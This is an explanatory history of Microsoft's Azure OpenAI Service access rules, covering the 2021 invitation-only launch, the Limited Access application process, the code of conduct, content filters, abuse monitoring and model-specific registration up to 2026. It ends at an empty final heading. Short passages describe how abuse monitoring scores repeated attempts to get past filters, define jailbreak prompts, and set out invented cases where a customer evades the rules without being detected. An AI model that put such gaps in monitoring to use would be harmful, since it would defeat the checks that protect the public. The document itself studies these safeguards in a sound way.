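# Microsoft's invitation-only launch of Azure OpenAI Service and its Limited Access policy

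## The November 2021 announcement

Azure OpenAI Service sells access to OpenAI's AI models, which run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft announced the service on 2 November 2021 at its Ignite conference and at first admitted only customers it had invited. It later called its admission rules Limited Access. They required customers to register, state what they wanted to use the models for (their "use case") and get Microsoft's approval. The service reached general availability, meaning that Microsoft sold it as ready for production, in January 2023, but customers still had to apply. By 2026 Microsoft had opened the models to all Azure customers by default and required registration only for certain models and for changes to the safety filters.

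### GPT-3 and access through an API

In 2021 the service offered models from the GPT-3 family, which OpenAI had introduced the year before. GPT-3 is a language model that continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The largest version has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and in September 2020 Microsoft called it the largest and most advanced language model in the world. OpenAI trained it on billions of pages of public text. It could summarise documents, answer questions and write computer code without separate training for each task. Users guided it by including a few examples of the desired output in the request, a technique called few-shot learning.

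An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another. When OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, a customer's software could send text over the internet to the computers running GPT-3 and get the model's continuation back. The customer never received the model itself. Every request came through an account, which OpenAI could decline to open or could close later. A developer that publishes a model for download gives up this control, since anyone with a copy can run it on their own machines and the developer can't revoke their access.

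OpenAI (2020) said it hosted GPT-3 instead of releasing it partly so that it could limit misuse. It had worried that GPT-2, the predecessor, would be used for disinformation, which is hard to prevent once a model is public. With GPT-3, it could restrict access to approved customers and uses, and cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam or astroturfing (campaigns that pose as grassroots movements). OpenAI also said that the API would bring in revenue, and that few organisations apart from large companies could afford to run models of that size themselves.

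A provider that hosts a model can inspect the text that passes through its machines, but it cannot directly see what customers do with that text afterwards, which is a good reason to ask about their purpose beforehand. OpenAI required a production review before any application could go live. The company asked who the end users were, how the developer planned to deal with misuse and how open-ended the application was. It gave particular weight to open-endedness. A tool that lets anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt is easier to abuse than one that restricts topics, caps the length of the output or has a person check it. OpenAI had been reviewing use cases in this way for more than a year when Microsoft launched its own service.

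Microsoft's right to sell the same models came from its partnership with OpenAI. In July 2019 it invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became the company's exclusive cloud provider and preferred partner for commercialising its technology (OpenAI, 2019). In September 2020 Microsoft licensed GPT-3 from OpenAI. Microsoft described the licence as exclusive, while OpenAI told developers on the same day that the deal did not affect their access through its API (OpenAI, 2020). The two statements were compatible because the licence shut out other companies but left OpenAI free to keep selling access to its own model. OpenAI's API already ran on Azure, so the new service of 2021 probably changed the seller and the terms more than the underlying infrastructure.

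### What Microsoft offered at Ignite

Microsoft (2021) gave the service a few lines in a conference summary that covered more than 90 new services and updates. The fullest account, Microsoft's same-day article *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*, is mostly a sales case. Businesses could already use GPT-3 through OpenAI, but some wanted additional security, control over who could use the system, private network connections, protections for their data, or room to scale up, which Azure would supply. Eric Boyd, the Microsoft vice president in charge of Azure AI, described the job as taking what OpenAI had released and adding "all the enterprise promises that businesses need". Companies that had tried ideas on OpenAI's API could move them to Azure for commercial use.

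Microsoft's examples were routine business uses. A sports franchise might turn transcripts of live television commentary into game highlights for a fan app, and its marketing team might use the model to brainstorm blog posts. Other firms could summarise the common complaints in their customer service logs.

Sarah Bird, Microsoft's responsible AI lead for Azure AI, made most of the safety case. She said that models like GPT-3 learn from vast amounts of internet data, which can include vulgar language, racial stereotypes and personally identifying information, so customers needed safeguards against harmful uses and unwanted output. Microsoft would therefore at first invite only customers with "well-defined use cases that incorporate responsible principles and strategies" for using the technology. Bird said that working with these first customers would also help Microsoft see how its safeguards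 performed in practice and what it had to adjust. Boyd similarly said that Microsoft expected to learn "what things need more polish".

Microsoft did not explain in the announcement what made a use case well defined or say how many customers it would invite. It said that software would filter both users' requests and the model's responses. Customers could adjust these filters, since language that suits a video game character may not suit a message to business executives. Microsoft would also monitor the service for possible abuse and help customers make sure that their own users kept to the intended purpose. It promised guidance too, such as advice to have a person judge the quality of the text or code the model produced.

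Commercial features such as private networking and access management keep outsiders away from a customer's data, but they don't stop the customer from generating spam. The invitation requirement and the monitoring are safety measures that address that danger. The filters are both a commercial feature and a safety measure. In its conference summary, Microsoft promoted its tools for checking output as a way to keep that output "business-appropriate", which any buyer would want, even one unconcerned about misuse. Because customers can loosen the filters, they protect customers from embarrassing output better than they protect the public from misuse by customers.

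Analysts at the time mostly discussed the commercial half of the announcement. In TechTarget's *Microsoft gives enterprises preview of Azure OpenAI service*, a Gartner analyst said that security, compliance and scalability were attractive features. Microsoft gave only safety and learning as its reasons for restricting access. It may also have had the ordinary reasons a company has to start small with an unfinished product, though it did not mention them.

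### What "invitation only" meant

Microsoft's *Book of News*, the official catalogue of the conference's announcements, lists the service as a preview, which customers can try before Microsoft declares it ready for general production use. It was "currently available by invitation only". An archived product page from early February 2022, Microsoft's *OpenAI Service PREVIEW*, is the best evidence of what this meant for companies without an invitation. They could leave their contact details to get updates on access, but Microsoft did not use the page to ask for a use case to assess or to promise them a place in line.

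Invitation-only access here means that the provider chooses whom to approach and outsiders have no procedure for getting in. It differs from a waiting list, where the provider records requests and expects to work through them, and from an open application, where anyone can apply and the provider decides. It also differs from a paid preview, which is open to anyone willing to pay for an unfinished product. Azure OpenAI Service was not a paid preview, since Microsoft still described its prices as "coming soon" three months after the launch.

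Two days after the announcement, Virtualization Review's *New Azure OpenAI Service Offers GPT-3 Natural Language Models* (2021) reported that readers could request access to the preview, which seems to conflict with an invitation-only launch. Microsoft may have taken requests in November and stopped by February, but it seems more likely that the reporter mistook a contact form for a request form. When Microsoft let customers apply in May 2022, in the announcement described in its *Build* article, it described the service as "previously available by invitation only".

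On 18 November 2021, sixteen days after Microsoft announced its invitation-only service at Ignite, OpenAI removed the waiting list for its own API (OpenAI, 2021). Developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately. Cuba, Iran and Russia were among the countries excluded, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021).

OpenAI still reviewed applications before they went live, monitored for misuse and offered developers a free content filter. It prohibited hate speech, harassment, spam, malware, deception and content meant to influence the political process. It also banned adult content, saying its system could not yet reliably tell harmful from acceptable uses. Developers could now experiment with GPT-3 and answer questions about their purpose later, before release, whereas Microsoft asked those questions before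 allowing any use.

From 18 November, a would-be abuser in a supported country could reach GPT-3 through OpenAI without an invitation. On its own product page, Microsoft directed people who wanted GPT-3 models to OpenAI's API. The invitations could therefore keep few people from using GPT-3, but they could limit what happened on Microsoft's own service, and they gave Microsoft a small group of customers on whom to test its safeguards. The availability of GPT-3 through OpenAI weakens Bird's first argument much more than the second.

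### Where Limited Access came from

Microsoft had already restricted another AI service, Custom Neural Voice, in much the same way. The service lets a customer build a synthetic voice from recordings of a real speaker, which creates a risk of impersonation. AT&T used it to give Bugs Bunny a voice in a Dallas shop, and the insurer Progressive used it for Flo, its advertising character. In Microsoft's launch post of 4 February, *Build a natural custom voice for your brand*, Liao (2021) cited harmful deepfakes and misleading content as part of the reason for limiting access, and sent interested customers to an intake form.

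Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?*, an article about the same release, defines "limited access" in a way that closely fits the later policy. Customers had to apply and get Microsoft's approval. The voice service had just become generally available, but Microsoft explained that this meant it was ready for production and offered in more Azure regions, "not that it is available to the general public". The trade publication InfoQ repeated the phrase within the month in *Microsoft Announces Limited Access to Its Neural Text-to-Speech AI* (2021).

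Approval was only one of the controls on the voice service. Microsoft also reviewed each potential use case, and its contracts obliged customers to get the voice actor's consent and to disclose that the voice was synthetic. The actor also had to record a statement acknowledging the project, which software compared with the training data to check that both came from the same person. GPT-3 had no equivalent of this last safeguard. A general text model has no counterpart to the voice actor who can consent, so control over its use has to depend more on reviewing the customer's purpose.

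The connection between the two services is fairly well documented. Both belonged to Azure Cognitive Services, Microsoft's family of ready-made AI products, and Bird and Boyd spoke for both. Liao wrote that Microsoft had designed the release of the voice service to protect "the rights of individuals and society" and to make it clear to people when they were dealing with a computer. A later documentation page, Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, uses the same phrases to introduce the restrictions on OpenAI's models but omits the reference to deepfakes.

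Microsoft restricted facial recognition later, on 21 June 2022. That day it published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules by which it designs and releases AI systems; the first had circulated inside the company since autumn 2019. Microsoft explained that a review under its responsible AI programme had led it to restrict the voice service, and that it would now apply similar controls to facial recognition. From that day new customers had to apply before they could use software that recognises faces, and existing customers had a year to win approval. Detecting that a picture contains a face needed no application. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* calls the new rules a "new Limited Access policy". The voice rules could have been a model for Azure OpenAI Service, but the face rules could not, because they came seven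 months after its launch.

Microsoft adopted the term "Limited Access" for Azure OpenAI Service in stages. At the launch it spoke only of invitations, and its February 2022 product page used the heading "Limited use". The earliest dated Microsoft document to connect the phrase "limited access" with the service appears to be *Public preview* (2022), a notice of 24 May that announced a "limited access preview" in lower case. Microsoft's policy for facial recognition, which capitalised the term, followed four weeks later.

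Azure OpenAI Service did not formally come under the Limited Access policy until some time later. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition*, a notice dated 15 July 2022, lists everything to which Limited Access applied: face identification and verification, celebrity recognition, Custom Neural Voice and speaker recognition. It omits Azure OpenAI Service, although customers already had to apply for that too. Microsoft may have left the service out because it was still a preview, but gave no explanation. When the service became generally available in January 2023, Microsoft wrote that developers had to apply and describe their intended use under "our Limited Access Framework". Microsoft later listed Azure OpenAI together with the voice and face services.

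## How Limited Access worked

Companies could apply for Azure OpenAI Service from 24 May 2022, and Microsoft revised the application procedure several times over the next two years. At first it still required a well-defined use case, as it had at launch. The 2024 procedure is easier to reconstruct because applicants published the questions and Microsoft set out the rules on a policy page in July 2024. The 2024 rules are not a reliable guide to what Microsoft asked of the customers it invited in 2021.

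### The application

Companies applied on behalf of an Azure subscription, the account through which a customer sets up and pays for Azure services. Anyone who tried to set up the service in an unapproved subscription got an error message with a link to the form, according to the University of Vienna's *Applying for OpenAI*. Once Microsoft had approved a subscription, other people with access to it could use the service. Microsoft said in *Exploring Azure OpenAI Service access options*, an undated guide for people on its training courses, that learners whose employer already had an approved subscription did not need to submit another request.

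Much of the form dealt with the applicant's identity. License Counter's *Azure OpenAI Service へのアクセスリクエストフォームの簡単翻訳* (2023), a Japanese translation of the form as it stood on 25 May 2023, lists questions about the company's address, website, phone number, industry and number of employees. Applicants could enter up to three subscriptions and had to give a company email address, since Microsoft rejected personal ones. They also had to confirm that the application was for their own use. If a consultancy wanted to build something for a client, the client had to apply.

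Applicants then chose their models and uses. The Japanese blogger hepokon365 (2024) copied out the form of 6 February 2024 in *Azure OpenAI Serviceの利用申請*. The form covered OpenAI's text models up to GPT-4 Turbo, the DALL-E image generators, the speech recogniser Whisper and a version of GPT-4 Turbo that could interpret images. Applicants who wanted the text models had to pick from a list of eleven uses, and for nearly all of these uses Microsoft specified who could use the finished application. The table gives examples.

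| Use on the February 2024 form | Main condition | Permitted users |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering and search | Results come only from trusted documents | Anyone, including people who have not signed in |
| Summarisation | The developer sets the topics in advance | Anyone, including people who have not signed in |
| Code generation | None beyond the coding purpose | Internal users and outsiders who have signed in |
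| Writing assistance | Business content or preset topics | Internal users and outsiders who have signed in |
| Journalism | Preset topics, no content for political campaigns | Internal users only |

Microsoft let anonymous members of the public use an application only if trusted documents or preset topics constrained its output. Outsiders had to sign in to use a writing assistant, which gives its users more freedom. The list did not include a general-purpose chatbot. Earlier, OpenAI had similar concerns about open-ended applications when it reviewed customers of its own API.

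Microsoft told applicants that it processed most forms within 24 hours, though some could take ten business days. One blogger selected four uses, left two questions about contacts at Microsoft blank and received approval the next day. The University of Vienna found that approval took one or two working days.

Under its July 2024 policy, Microsoft granted access at its "sole discretion", based on eligibility criteria and a vetting process. Approved customers could use the service only for the uses they had selected, and Microsoft could ask them to verify their information again. Organisations passed this restriction on to their own staff. UT Dallas' *Azure OpenAI Service Onboarding Process* (2024) warns that university projects must stay within the use on record and submit another form for any additional use.

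### Eligibility, use-case review and attestation

Eligibility depended on the customer's relationship with Microsoft. In May 2023, Microsoft rejected an applicant as "Unmanaged", and the applicant asked on its support forum what this meant (naka, 2023, *Azure OpenAI Limited Access*). A Microsoft employee replied that managed customers work with Microsoft account teams, and that the company was not accepting requests to become a managed customer. The employee attributed the restrictions to demand for the service and did not mention any problem with the intended use.

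How strictly Microsoft applied the managed-customer condition is unclear. When it added ChatGPT to the service in March 2023, it gave initial access only to managed customers and partners, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *ChatGPT in Preview on Azure OpenAI Service* (2023). Its July 2024 policy uses the looser phrase "approved enterprise customers and partners". Yet on a general page about Limited Access that was still online in July 2025, Microsoft restricted all such services to managed customers and included Azure OpenAI in the list. The undated training guide lets learners apply with a personal free-tier subscription if they give a work email address. Microsoft probably admitted many customers without an account team, at least by 2024.

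In a use-case review, Microsoft assessed what the customer planned to build. CIO Dive reported in January 2023 that Microsoft could refuse an application with a high potential for misuse, such as a content creation tool that lets unauthenticated users generate unconstrained text on any topic. An otherwise eligible company could fail on these grounds, but might pass if it made users sign in or narrowed the topics.

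A later Microsoft product page lists two criteria for approving uses: responsible use and Microsoft's capacity to serve the customer. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that Microsoft thought a project was dangerous.

Attestation requires less of Microsoft, which may accept a customer's formal statement of what it will do without examining the project. The July 2024 policy required customers to "attest to any and all use cases", which they did by selecting entries on the form. A false attestation breaks the rules and gives Microsoft grounds to cut off the customer's access, but a dishonest applicant can still be admitted.

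By 2024 Microsoft seems to have relied more on applicants' attestations than on review of individual projects. It had already judged the categories when it drew up the list, and applicants certified that their projects belonged in one of them. Microsoft could learn little about a particular product from the selections alone. In the training guide, it even told learners which boxes to tick, such as "For this demo, select the first three options". A one-day turnaround also leaves little time for close review, although Microsoft may have examined some applications more thoroughly. The change had begun by April 2023, when a consultant wrote in Lunavi's *Getting Started with Azure OpenAI* (2023) that applying "used to require a lot more justification" but now took only a short form.

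According to Microsoft's FAQ, customers once had to reapply for each new use but could now attest to it on a separate form. New applicants could not use that form. When Tompkins (2023), in *Use cases for OpenAI model access*, asked for the link in March 2023, a Microsoft employee replied that the company needed an original application before it would consider an additional use, and suggested applying through the main form with gaming as the industry.

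### One approval or two

Microsoft's documents differ on how many approvals a customer needed. According to *Describe Azure OpenAI's access and responsible AI policies*, a training page online in June 2024, customers had to submit a form for experimentation "and again for approval for use in production". The policy page of July 2024 describes a single registration in which customers attested to their uses, plus further forms for new uses and for changes to the safety controls.

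The February 2024 form required a separate production application only from members of two Microsoft programmes for outside experts, and only if they had registered to build demonstrations. This rule would have been redundant if every customer had needed a second approval, so the training page probably describes an older arrangement. That would fit the consultant's memory of a more demanding process and resemble OpenAI's practice of reviewing apps before they went live.

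It is less clear when that two-stage arrangement applied. In May 2022 Microsoft announced an application for access without mentioning a second one for production. In January 2023 it told developers to describe their intended use "before they are given access to the service", as CIO Dive quoted it. Neither statement rules out a later check or supports a firm date for one. The training page can't date the rule either, because Microsoft kept the two-stage wording there until at least November 2025.

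### The code of conduct

Approved customers also had to follow a code of conduct. The July 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* required them to provide meaningful human oversight, put strong technical limits on inputs and outputs, test their applications thoroughly, establish feedback channels and take measures against fraudulent accounts. These duties applied "as appropriate for the application and circumstances", which left customers considerable room to decide what was enough.

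Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models*, guidance from April 2026, gives examples of such measures. A developer can cap the length of prompts and responses, or limit users' conversations with a fictional character to a fixed set of subjects. Testing includes red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and then measuring how often each kind of harm occurs. For oversight, a developer can design the product so that people review and edit text before accepting it. Feedback channels can include buttons for marking an answer as inaccurate or harmful. Microsoft recommends these measures but says that not all of them suit every application.

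The prohibitions in the 2024 code were more specific. Customers could use the service only for the purposes they had identified to Microsoft. They could not build chatbots for erotic, romantic or companionship purposes, imitate specific people without their consent, or let end users create their own chatbots without oversight. Microsoft also banned manipulation, discriminatory social scoring, facial recognition for US state and local police, and attempts to infer emotions from someone's face or voice. If an application could seriously affect a person's finances, legal position, job prospects or rights, it could not make decisions without appropriate human oversight.

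Separate rules covered content such as hate speech, malware, child sexual exploitation and support for terrorism. Microsoft prohibited sexually graphic material even when it depicted consenting adults. Customers could handle prohibited content to train and test safety systems, within limits.

Microsoft can look for hate speech in the text that passes through its service, but it is much harder to tell from that text whether a customer has gone beyond its registered use or whether an official checked a decision before it took effect.

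### Content filters and abuse monitoring

In May 2022 Microsoft said that its content filters could catch sexual, violent and hateful content and content related to self-harm, and that a response team could update them quickly, for instance to block a new racial slur. By June 2024 the service checked prompts and responses in real time and stopped generating content that exceeded the configured threshold, according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*.

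Abuse monitoring looks for patterns over time, so it can catch a user who sends many slightly different requests until one gets past a filter. Under the June 2024 rules, Microsoft stored all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days for this purpose. Its employees could read them only if the monitoring system had flagged them and a manager had approved access. Journey of the Geek's *Azure OpenAI Service*, a blog post from March 2023, already described 30 days of storage for human evaluation.

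Microsoft had partly automated the review by early 2025. According to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, classifiers first label harmful content and rate its severity. Other software scores the customer's behaviour, with higher scores for frequent severe content or repeated attempts to get around the safeguards. An AI model may then check a sample of the flagged material, and Microsoft employees may review it if the automated review is unavailable or its confidence is too low. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can suspend or end access if the customer does not act, or if the abuse is severe or recurs.

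This storage was a problem for customers with confidential data. In February 2023 a prospective user in Japan wrote that the country's privacy law required them to opt out (kaz, 2023, *How to opt out the logging and human review process*). To opt out at the time, customers had to meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria and have "a low-risk use case". By July 2024 customers had to submit a further application to modify the monitoring, and another to modify the filters. Only managed customers and partners qualified for either, and Microsoft restricted the permitted uses further.

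Microsoft said it offered the exemption from monitoring because some customers had sensitive or legally regulated data, had no right to let Microsoft store it, and posed a low risk of misuse. With storage off, Microsoft employees had no saved prompts to review, and the company acknowledged that it might detect abuse less accurately.

Microsoft did not say why the customer also had to be managed. An account team knows the customer and can follow up on a problem, which may partly make up for the missing record. But a small medical or legal practice without an account team could not qualify, even though it may have the same duty of confidentiality as a large one.

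### CarMax's review summaries

When Microsoft opened applications in May 2022, its main example was CarMax, the largest used-car retailer in the United States. CarMax used GPT-3 to condense about 100,000 customer reviews into a short summary for every make, model and year it sold, about 5,000 in all. Shoppers could read, for instance, whether a car was comfortable or suited a family. A CarMax engineer told Microsoft that the job would have taken the editorial team 11 years.

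CarMax began this work on OpenAI's API and moved to Azure to expand it, so the summaries are only partly a product of Microsoft's service. They still illustrate what Microsoft wanted from applicants. The source material and subject were fixed, and shoppers read the finished text but could not prompt the model. Before publication, CarMax had people check that the output was accurate and met its content standards.

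People can check a short text faster than they can write one, which probably accounts for most of the saving. An editor would still have had to read some 20 reviews to verify a summary fully.

Human checking may not have been compulsory for everyone in 2022. TechTarget's *Microsoft invites access to Azure OpenAI Service, GPT-3* presents it as a requirement for all organisations that used the service, but Microsoft described it only as "one important way" in which CarMax and others met the criteria. Under the form of February 2024, CarMax's project would clearly have fit the summarisation category, for which Microsoft gave product reviews as an example.

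### Two illustrations under the 2024 rules

The following two cases are invented. They apply the February 2024 form and the July 2024 code of conduct, and Microsoft may have decided similar cases differently in other years.

Suppose a start-up wants to build a companionship chatbot for lonely older people. The bot would remember their stories, ask about their day and avoid all sexual content. The form has no suitable category, since its chat uses cover only scoped questions answered from trusted documents. The code also prohibits chatbots "used for companionship purposes", with no exception for benevolent ones. Labelling the bot as entertainment would not avoid the ban, because Microsoft allowed such labels only for chatbots that claim special wisdom or knowledge.

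The start-up could still select the ordinary chat category and build the companion. It would then break the code of conduct twice, by offering a prohibited product and by exceeding its registered use. Microsoft might not notice for some time. A filter for hate or violence would not block a friendly conversation about grandchildren, and such conversations need not produce the patterns of harmful content that abuse monitoring is meant to detect. Microsoft would probably learn of the product only from its marketing or a complaint.

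In the second case, a public agency wants a system that reads benefit claims, decides whether to pay and notifies claimants, with no official involved. A wrong refusal could leave someone unable to pay the rent. The code prohibits this design, even if the system is highly accurate, because it would make decisions that affect people's finances without human oversight.

The agency could probably use the model for part of the job. The form permits summarising documents and extracting information, so the model could pull the relevant facts from a claim for an official, who would read the file and decide. Microsoft was not opposed to automating this kind of work in general. In March 2023, its *ChatGPT is now available in Azure OpenAI Service* listed "automating claims processing" among the uses of the new ChatGPT offering.

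Microsoft required "appropriate" oversight but did not say in the code how much the official has to do. An official who approves hundreds of recommendations an hour without opening the files adds little protection for claimants, yet the agency could describe the arrangement as human review. Microsoft could not check this from its logs, which contain what the agency sent to the model and what came back, but no record of what the official did next.

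## What general availability changed, and what stayed restricted

Microsoft made three changes that are easy to confuse. It let companies apply without an invitation in May 2022, declared the service generally available, meaning ready for production, in January 2023, and stopped asking every customer to register sometime between July and September 2024. Customers therefore still needed Microsoft's permission to use the service for at least 18 months after it became generally available.

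This confused some customers. In *When Azure OpenAi will be available to general public?* (2023), a September thread on Microsoft's community forum, one user answered "GA now". A later reply pointed out that Azure still blocked customers from setting up the service and sent them to an application form. Both replies were right, because the service was generally available but customers still had to apply for access.

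| Date | What Microsoft changed | What it still required |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Opened applications for the preview | Approval of the customer |
| January 2023 | Declared the service generally available | An application describing the intended use |
| September 2023 | Ended the separate waiting list for GPT-4 | Registration for the service |
| July–September 2024 | Ended general registration | Registration for selected models, such as o1 |
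| August 2025 | Released GPT-5 | Registration for the main model, but not for the smaller or chat versions |
| September 2026 | Opened GPT-6 Astra to all customers within 11 days of its release | Approval to turn off filters or abuse monitoring |

### Applications open, May 2022

On 24 May 2022 Microsoft offered approved customers 25 OpenAI models. They included four sizes of GPT-3, the Codex models for writing computer code, and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. Companies that Microsoft had not approached could now request access, although Microsoft still decided who got it.

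Weights & Biases' *Microsoft Expands Azure OpenAI Service Availability*, a short report from the same day, attributed the limited access to the service's preview status and to concerns about users. The preview status can't fully explain the limits, because Microsoft still required applications after the preview ended.

### General availability, January 2023

Much of the preparation for general availability addressed what a business would want before building a product on the service, rather than who could use it. According to Microsoft's change log, *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*, the company raised the request limits in December 2022 to 20 per second for the Davinci models, the largest in the GPT-3 family, and 50 per second for the others. It also let customers encrypt their training data and customised models with their own keys, and added compliance with SOC 2, a standard auditors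 use to assess how a service provider protects data.

In the January announcement, Microsoft promised "production scale with industry-leading uptime" and said that its own products, such as the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, ran on the same service. It named the start-up Moveworks, the broadcaster Al Jazeera and the accounting firm KPMG as customers. It offered other businesses only the chance to "apply for access".

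Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Launches Azure OpenAI* (2023) described the service as ready for production but still limited in sign-ups. The article also reported that Microsoft's landing page for the service still carried the label "preview".

General availability of the service did not extend to every model in it either. Microsoft's January announcement listed the image generator DALL-E 2 among the models businesses could apply for, but its change log records the model's public preview only in April. General availability also indicated how finished a product was, but almost nothing about whether Microsoft would let a customer use it. When GPT-4 became generally available in May 2023, customers still had to get through a separate waiting list to use it.

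### Whether the content filters were on

Microsoft also wrote in its January announcement that the service's safeguards included content filters that "constantly monitor" both what customers send to the service and what the models generate.

In its December 2022 change log entry, Microsoft wrote that content filtering was "temporarily off by default" and that it would re-enable the filters in the first quarter of 2023. Customers who wanted filtering in the meantime could ask Azure Support to turn it on for their subscription. Those who wanted it to stay off could apply for an exemption, which Microsoft reserved for low-risk uses. In the January entry, Microsoft listed general availability and some new models but did not mention filters, and in February it wrote that content filtering "is on by default."

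According to the log, the filters were off by default in December and on by default by some point in February. Their setting on the day of the January announcement is uncertain, because the entries give only the month and Microsoft may have switched the filters back on before recording the change. They were probably off at launch for any customer who had not asked for them.

The announcement does not strictly contradict this. Microsoft did not write that filtering was on by default, and the description would have been accurate for customers who had contacted Support. But most readers would have assumed it applied to every customer, and it was probably false for those on the default setting.

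Microsoft could still discover abuse by customers on that setting after the fact, because it wrote in the same December entry that it logged requests and responses to detect misuse. It also had the applications on file. But these customers no longer had the software that would have blocked a harmful response before anyone saw it. Microsoft did not explain in the log why it had turned the filters off, and did not report how many customers asked for them back.

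While the filters were off, customers had to contact Microsoft to get filtering, but from February it was on by default and they had to apply to have it removed, as Microsoft had always intended under the policy.

### Changes for existing customers, 2022–2024

Microsoft introduced the procedure for changing the filters or turning off the logging in December 2022, a month before general availability. The procedure outlasted general registration and was still in force in 2026.

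In March 2023, Microsoft introduced the separate form for additional uses and released GPT-4 in preview. Existing customers had to submit another application for GPT-4, so a company with an approved subscription and an approved use could still lack access to the newest model.

Microsoft ended the waiting list for GPT-4 in September 2023, but noted in the change log that the Limited Access registration requirements still applied to all Azure OpenAI models. Existing customers could use GPT-4 without a further request in regions where it was available, but new customers still had to apply for access to the service.

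From November 2023, all customers could also adjust the filters without approval. They could choose how severe hateful, violent, sexual or self-harm content had to be before the service blocked it, including blocking only the most severe. They needed approval to turn the filters off.

Microsoft meanwhile made the default settings stricter. In November 2023 it introduced a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its rules, but left it off by default. In July 2024 it turned on jailbreak filtering by default for new deployments of GPT models, without changing existing ones. General registration ended within about two months of that change, but Microsoft did not present the stricter defaults as a replacement for registration.

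### When general registration ended

Microsoft's change log has no entry for the end of general registration, arguably the largest change to the policy since 2022, but other documents narrow down the date considerably.

When Microsoft released GPT-4o in May 2024, it still told new customers to apply by form, and its July policy page required everyone to register. On 20 July, Shitrit (2024) complained in *Azure OpenAI registration forms are closed or not working* that one link to the form was broken and another led to a form that had closed. On 21 July, a Microsoft employee replied that it should now work and supplied a link for applications.

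On 24 September another customer wrote in the same thread that the form was still closed. The customer quoted a new sentence from Microsoft's documentation, "all Azure customers are eligible for access to Azure OpenAI models", and asked whether that meant there was no longer a form to fill in.

By autumn 2024, Microsoft had apparently stopped requiring a registration form for most Azure OpenAI models. *Diff Insight Report* (2024), a record of edits to the company's documentation, shows that Microsoft's overview of the service had said customers did not need a form "to access most Azure OpenAI models". In an edit logged on 6 November 2024, Microsoft replaced this passage with instructions for getting started. By February 2025, the overview page had a note that "some" models or features required a form. That month, a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support forum confirmed, in reply to Efff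 dd (2025), in *OpenAI per Subscription*, that customers no longer had to complete a form for each subscription.

The change happened before 6 November 2024 according to a Microsoft document, and by 24 September according to the customer's quotation. It most likely happened between 21 July and 24 September. These dates come from documentation and support replies, so Azure's systems may have stopped enforcing the requirement a little earlier or later.

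Microsoft did not correct all of its pages. In July 2025, its general Limited Access page still made no distinction between OpenAI models. *Data and Privacy*, a Microsoft FAQ that was online in December 2025, still included instructions for registering a new use. The FAQ repeats the March 2023 change log almost word for word, including the phrase "Now, we're releasing a new process", so it is almost certainly a leftover. Anyone who relied on these pages would have thought the policy much stricter than it was.

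### Restrictions on individual models

Microsoft kept applications after it opened the service and began to require them for particular models, starting with OpenAI's o1 series in September 2024. Customers had to register and meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria to use o1-preview and o1-mini, which are reasoning models that spend time working through a problem before they answer. At first, approved customers could use the models only in a testing area on Microsoft's website. From October, they could also connect their own software.

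The full o1 model followed in December. Customers with access to o1-preview did not have to reapply, but Microsoft put them on a waiting list for the new model. It also required registration for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model that it released in January 2025. By 8 March 2025, less than three months after the full o1 model's release, Microsoft had removed the registration requirement for both o1 and o3-mini from its models page, according to *Diff Insight Report* (2025).

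Microsoft restricted other models in their place. In March 2025 it required registration for computer-use-preview, a model for operating computer software. Customers who already had access to other restricted models had to apply for this one too. Microsoft also restricted the image generator gpt-image-1 in April, a smaller version in October and the successor, gpt-image-1.5, in December.

A generally available model on Azure could still have restricted access. InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Now Generally Available on Microsoft Azure AI Foundry* (2025) reported in August that Microsoft had released the GPT-5 models on Azure AI Foundry, the platform that now included Azure OpenAI and that Microsoft later renamed Microsoft Foundry. *What's new in Azure AI Foundry* (Brady, 2025) explained that customers had to register for the main model, gpt-5. They could use gpt-5-mini, gpt-5-nano and gpt-5-chat without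 registering.

Microsoft charged the same standard rates for gpt-5-chat and gpt-5, $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so price did not determine which model required registration. The main model, gpt-5, was the one for long reasoning tasks. Microsoft also restricted the newest version of its model router, a tool that chooses a model for each request. The router could choose among the GPT-5 models, so an unrestricted version might have let customers use gpt-5 without registering.

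Customers who already had access to o3, an earlier reasoning model, did not need to apply for gpt-5. Registration for gpt-5 also covered gpt-5-codex, a programming model that Microsoft added in September 2025. Since one approval could carry over to later and more capable models, Microsoft seems to have been assessing the customer more than the model or project. One exception was computer-use-preview, which required a separate application.

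GPT-6 Astra had a much shorter period of restricted access. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026. Microsoft said that day, in *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model was beginning to roll out through the "Microsoft Foundry Limited Access Program" and would reach more participating customers over the coming days. Microsoft did not explain there how customers joined the programme or how it chose them.

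Like Microsoft, OpenAI has released a model in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers within days.

By 14 September, Microsoft had revised its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), to describe the model as "now generally available for all customers". This time, general availability and open access arrived together. The restriction had lasted at most 11 days, compared with six months for the GPT-4 waiting list.

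On 17 November 2026 Microsoft (2026) released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as generally available from the first day. It described three ways to deploy them and listed no registration requirement for any of the three. Customers probably did not have to register, because Microsoft's policy by then was to admit all customers unless it indicated otherwise. The "generally available" label alone would not show this, given what happened with GPT-5.

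### What still needed approval in 2026

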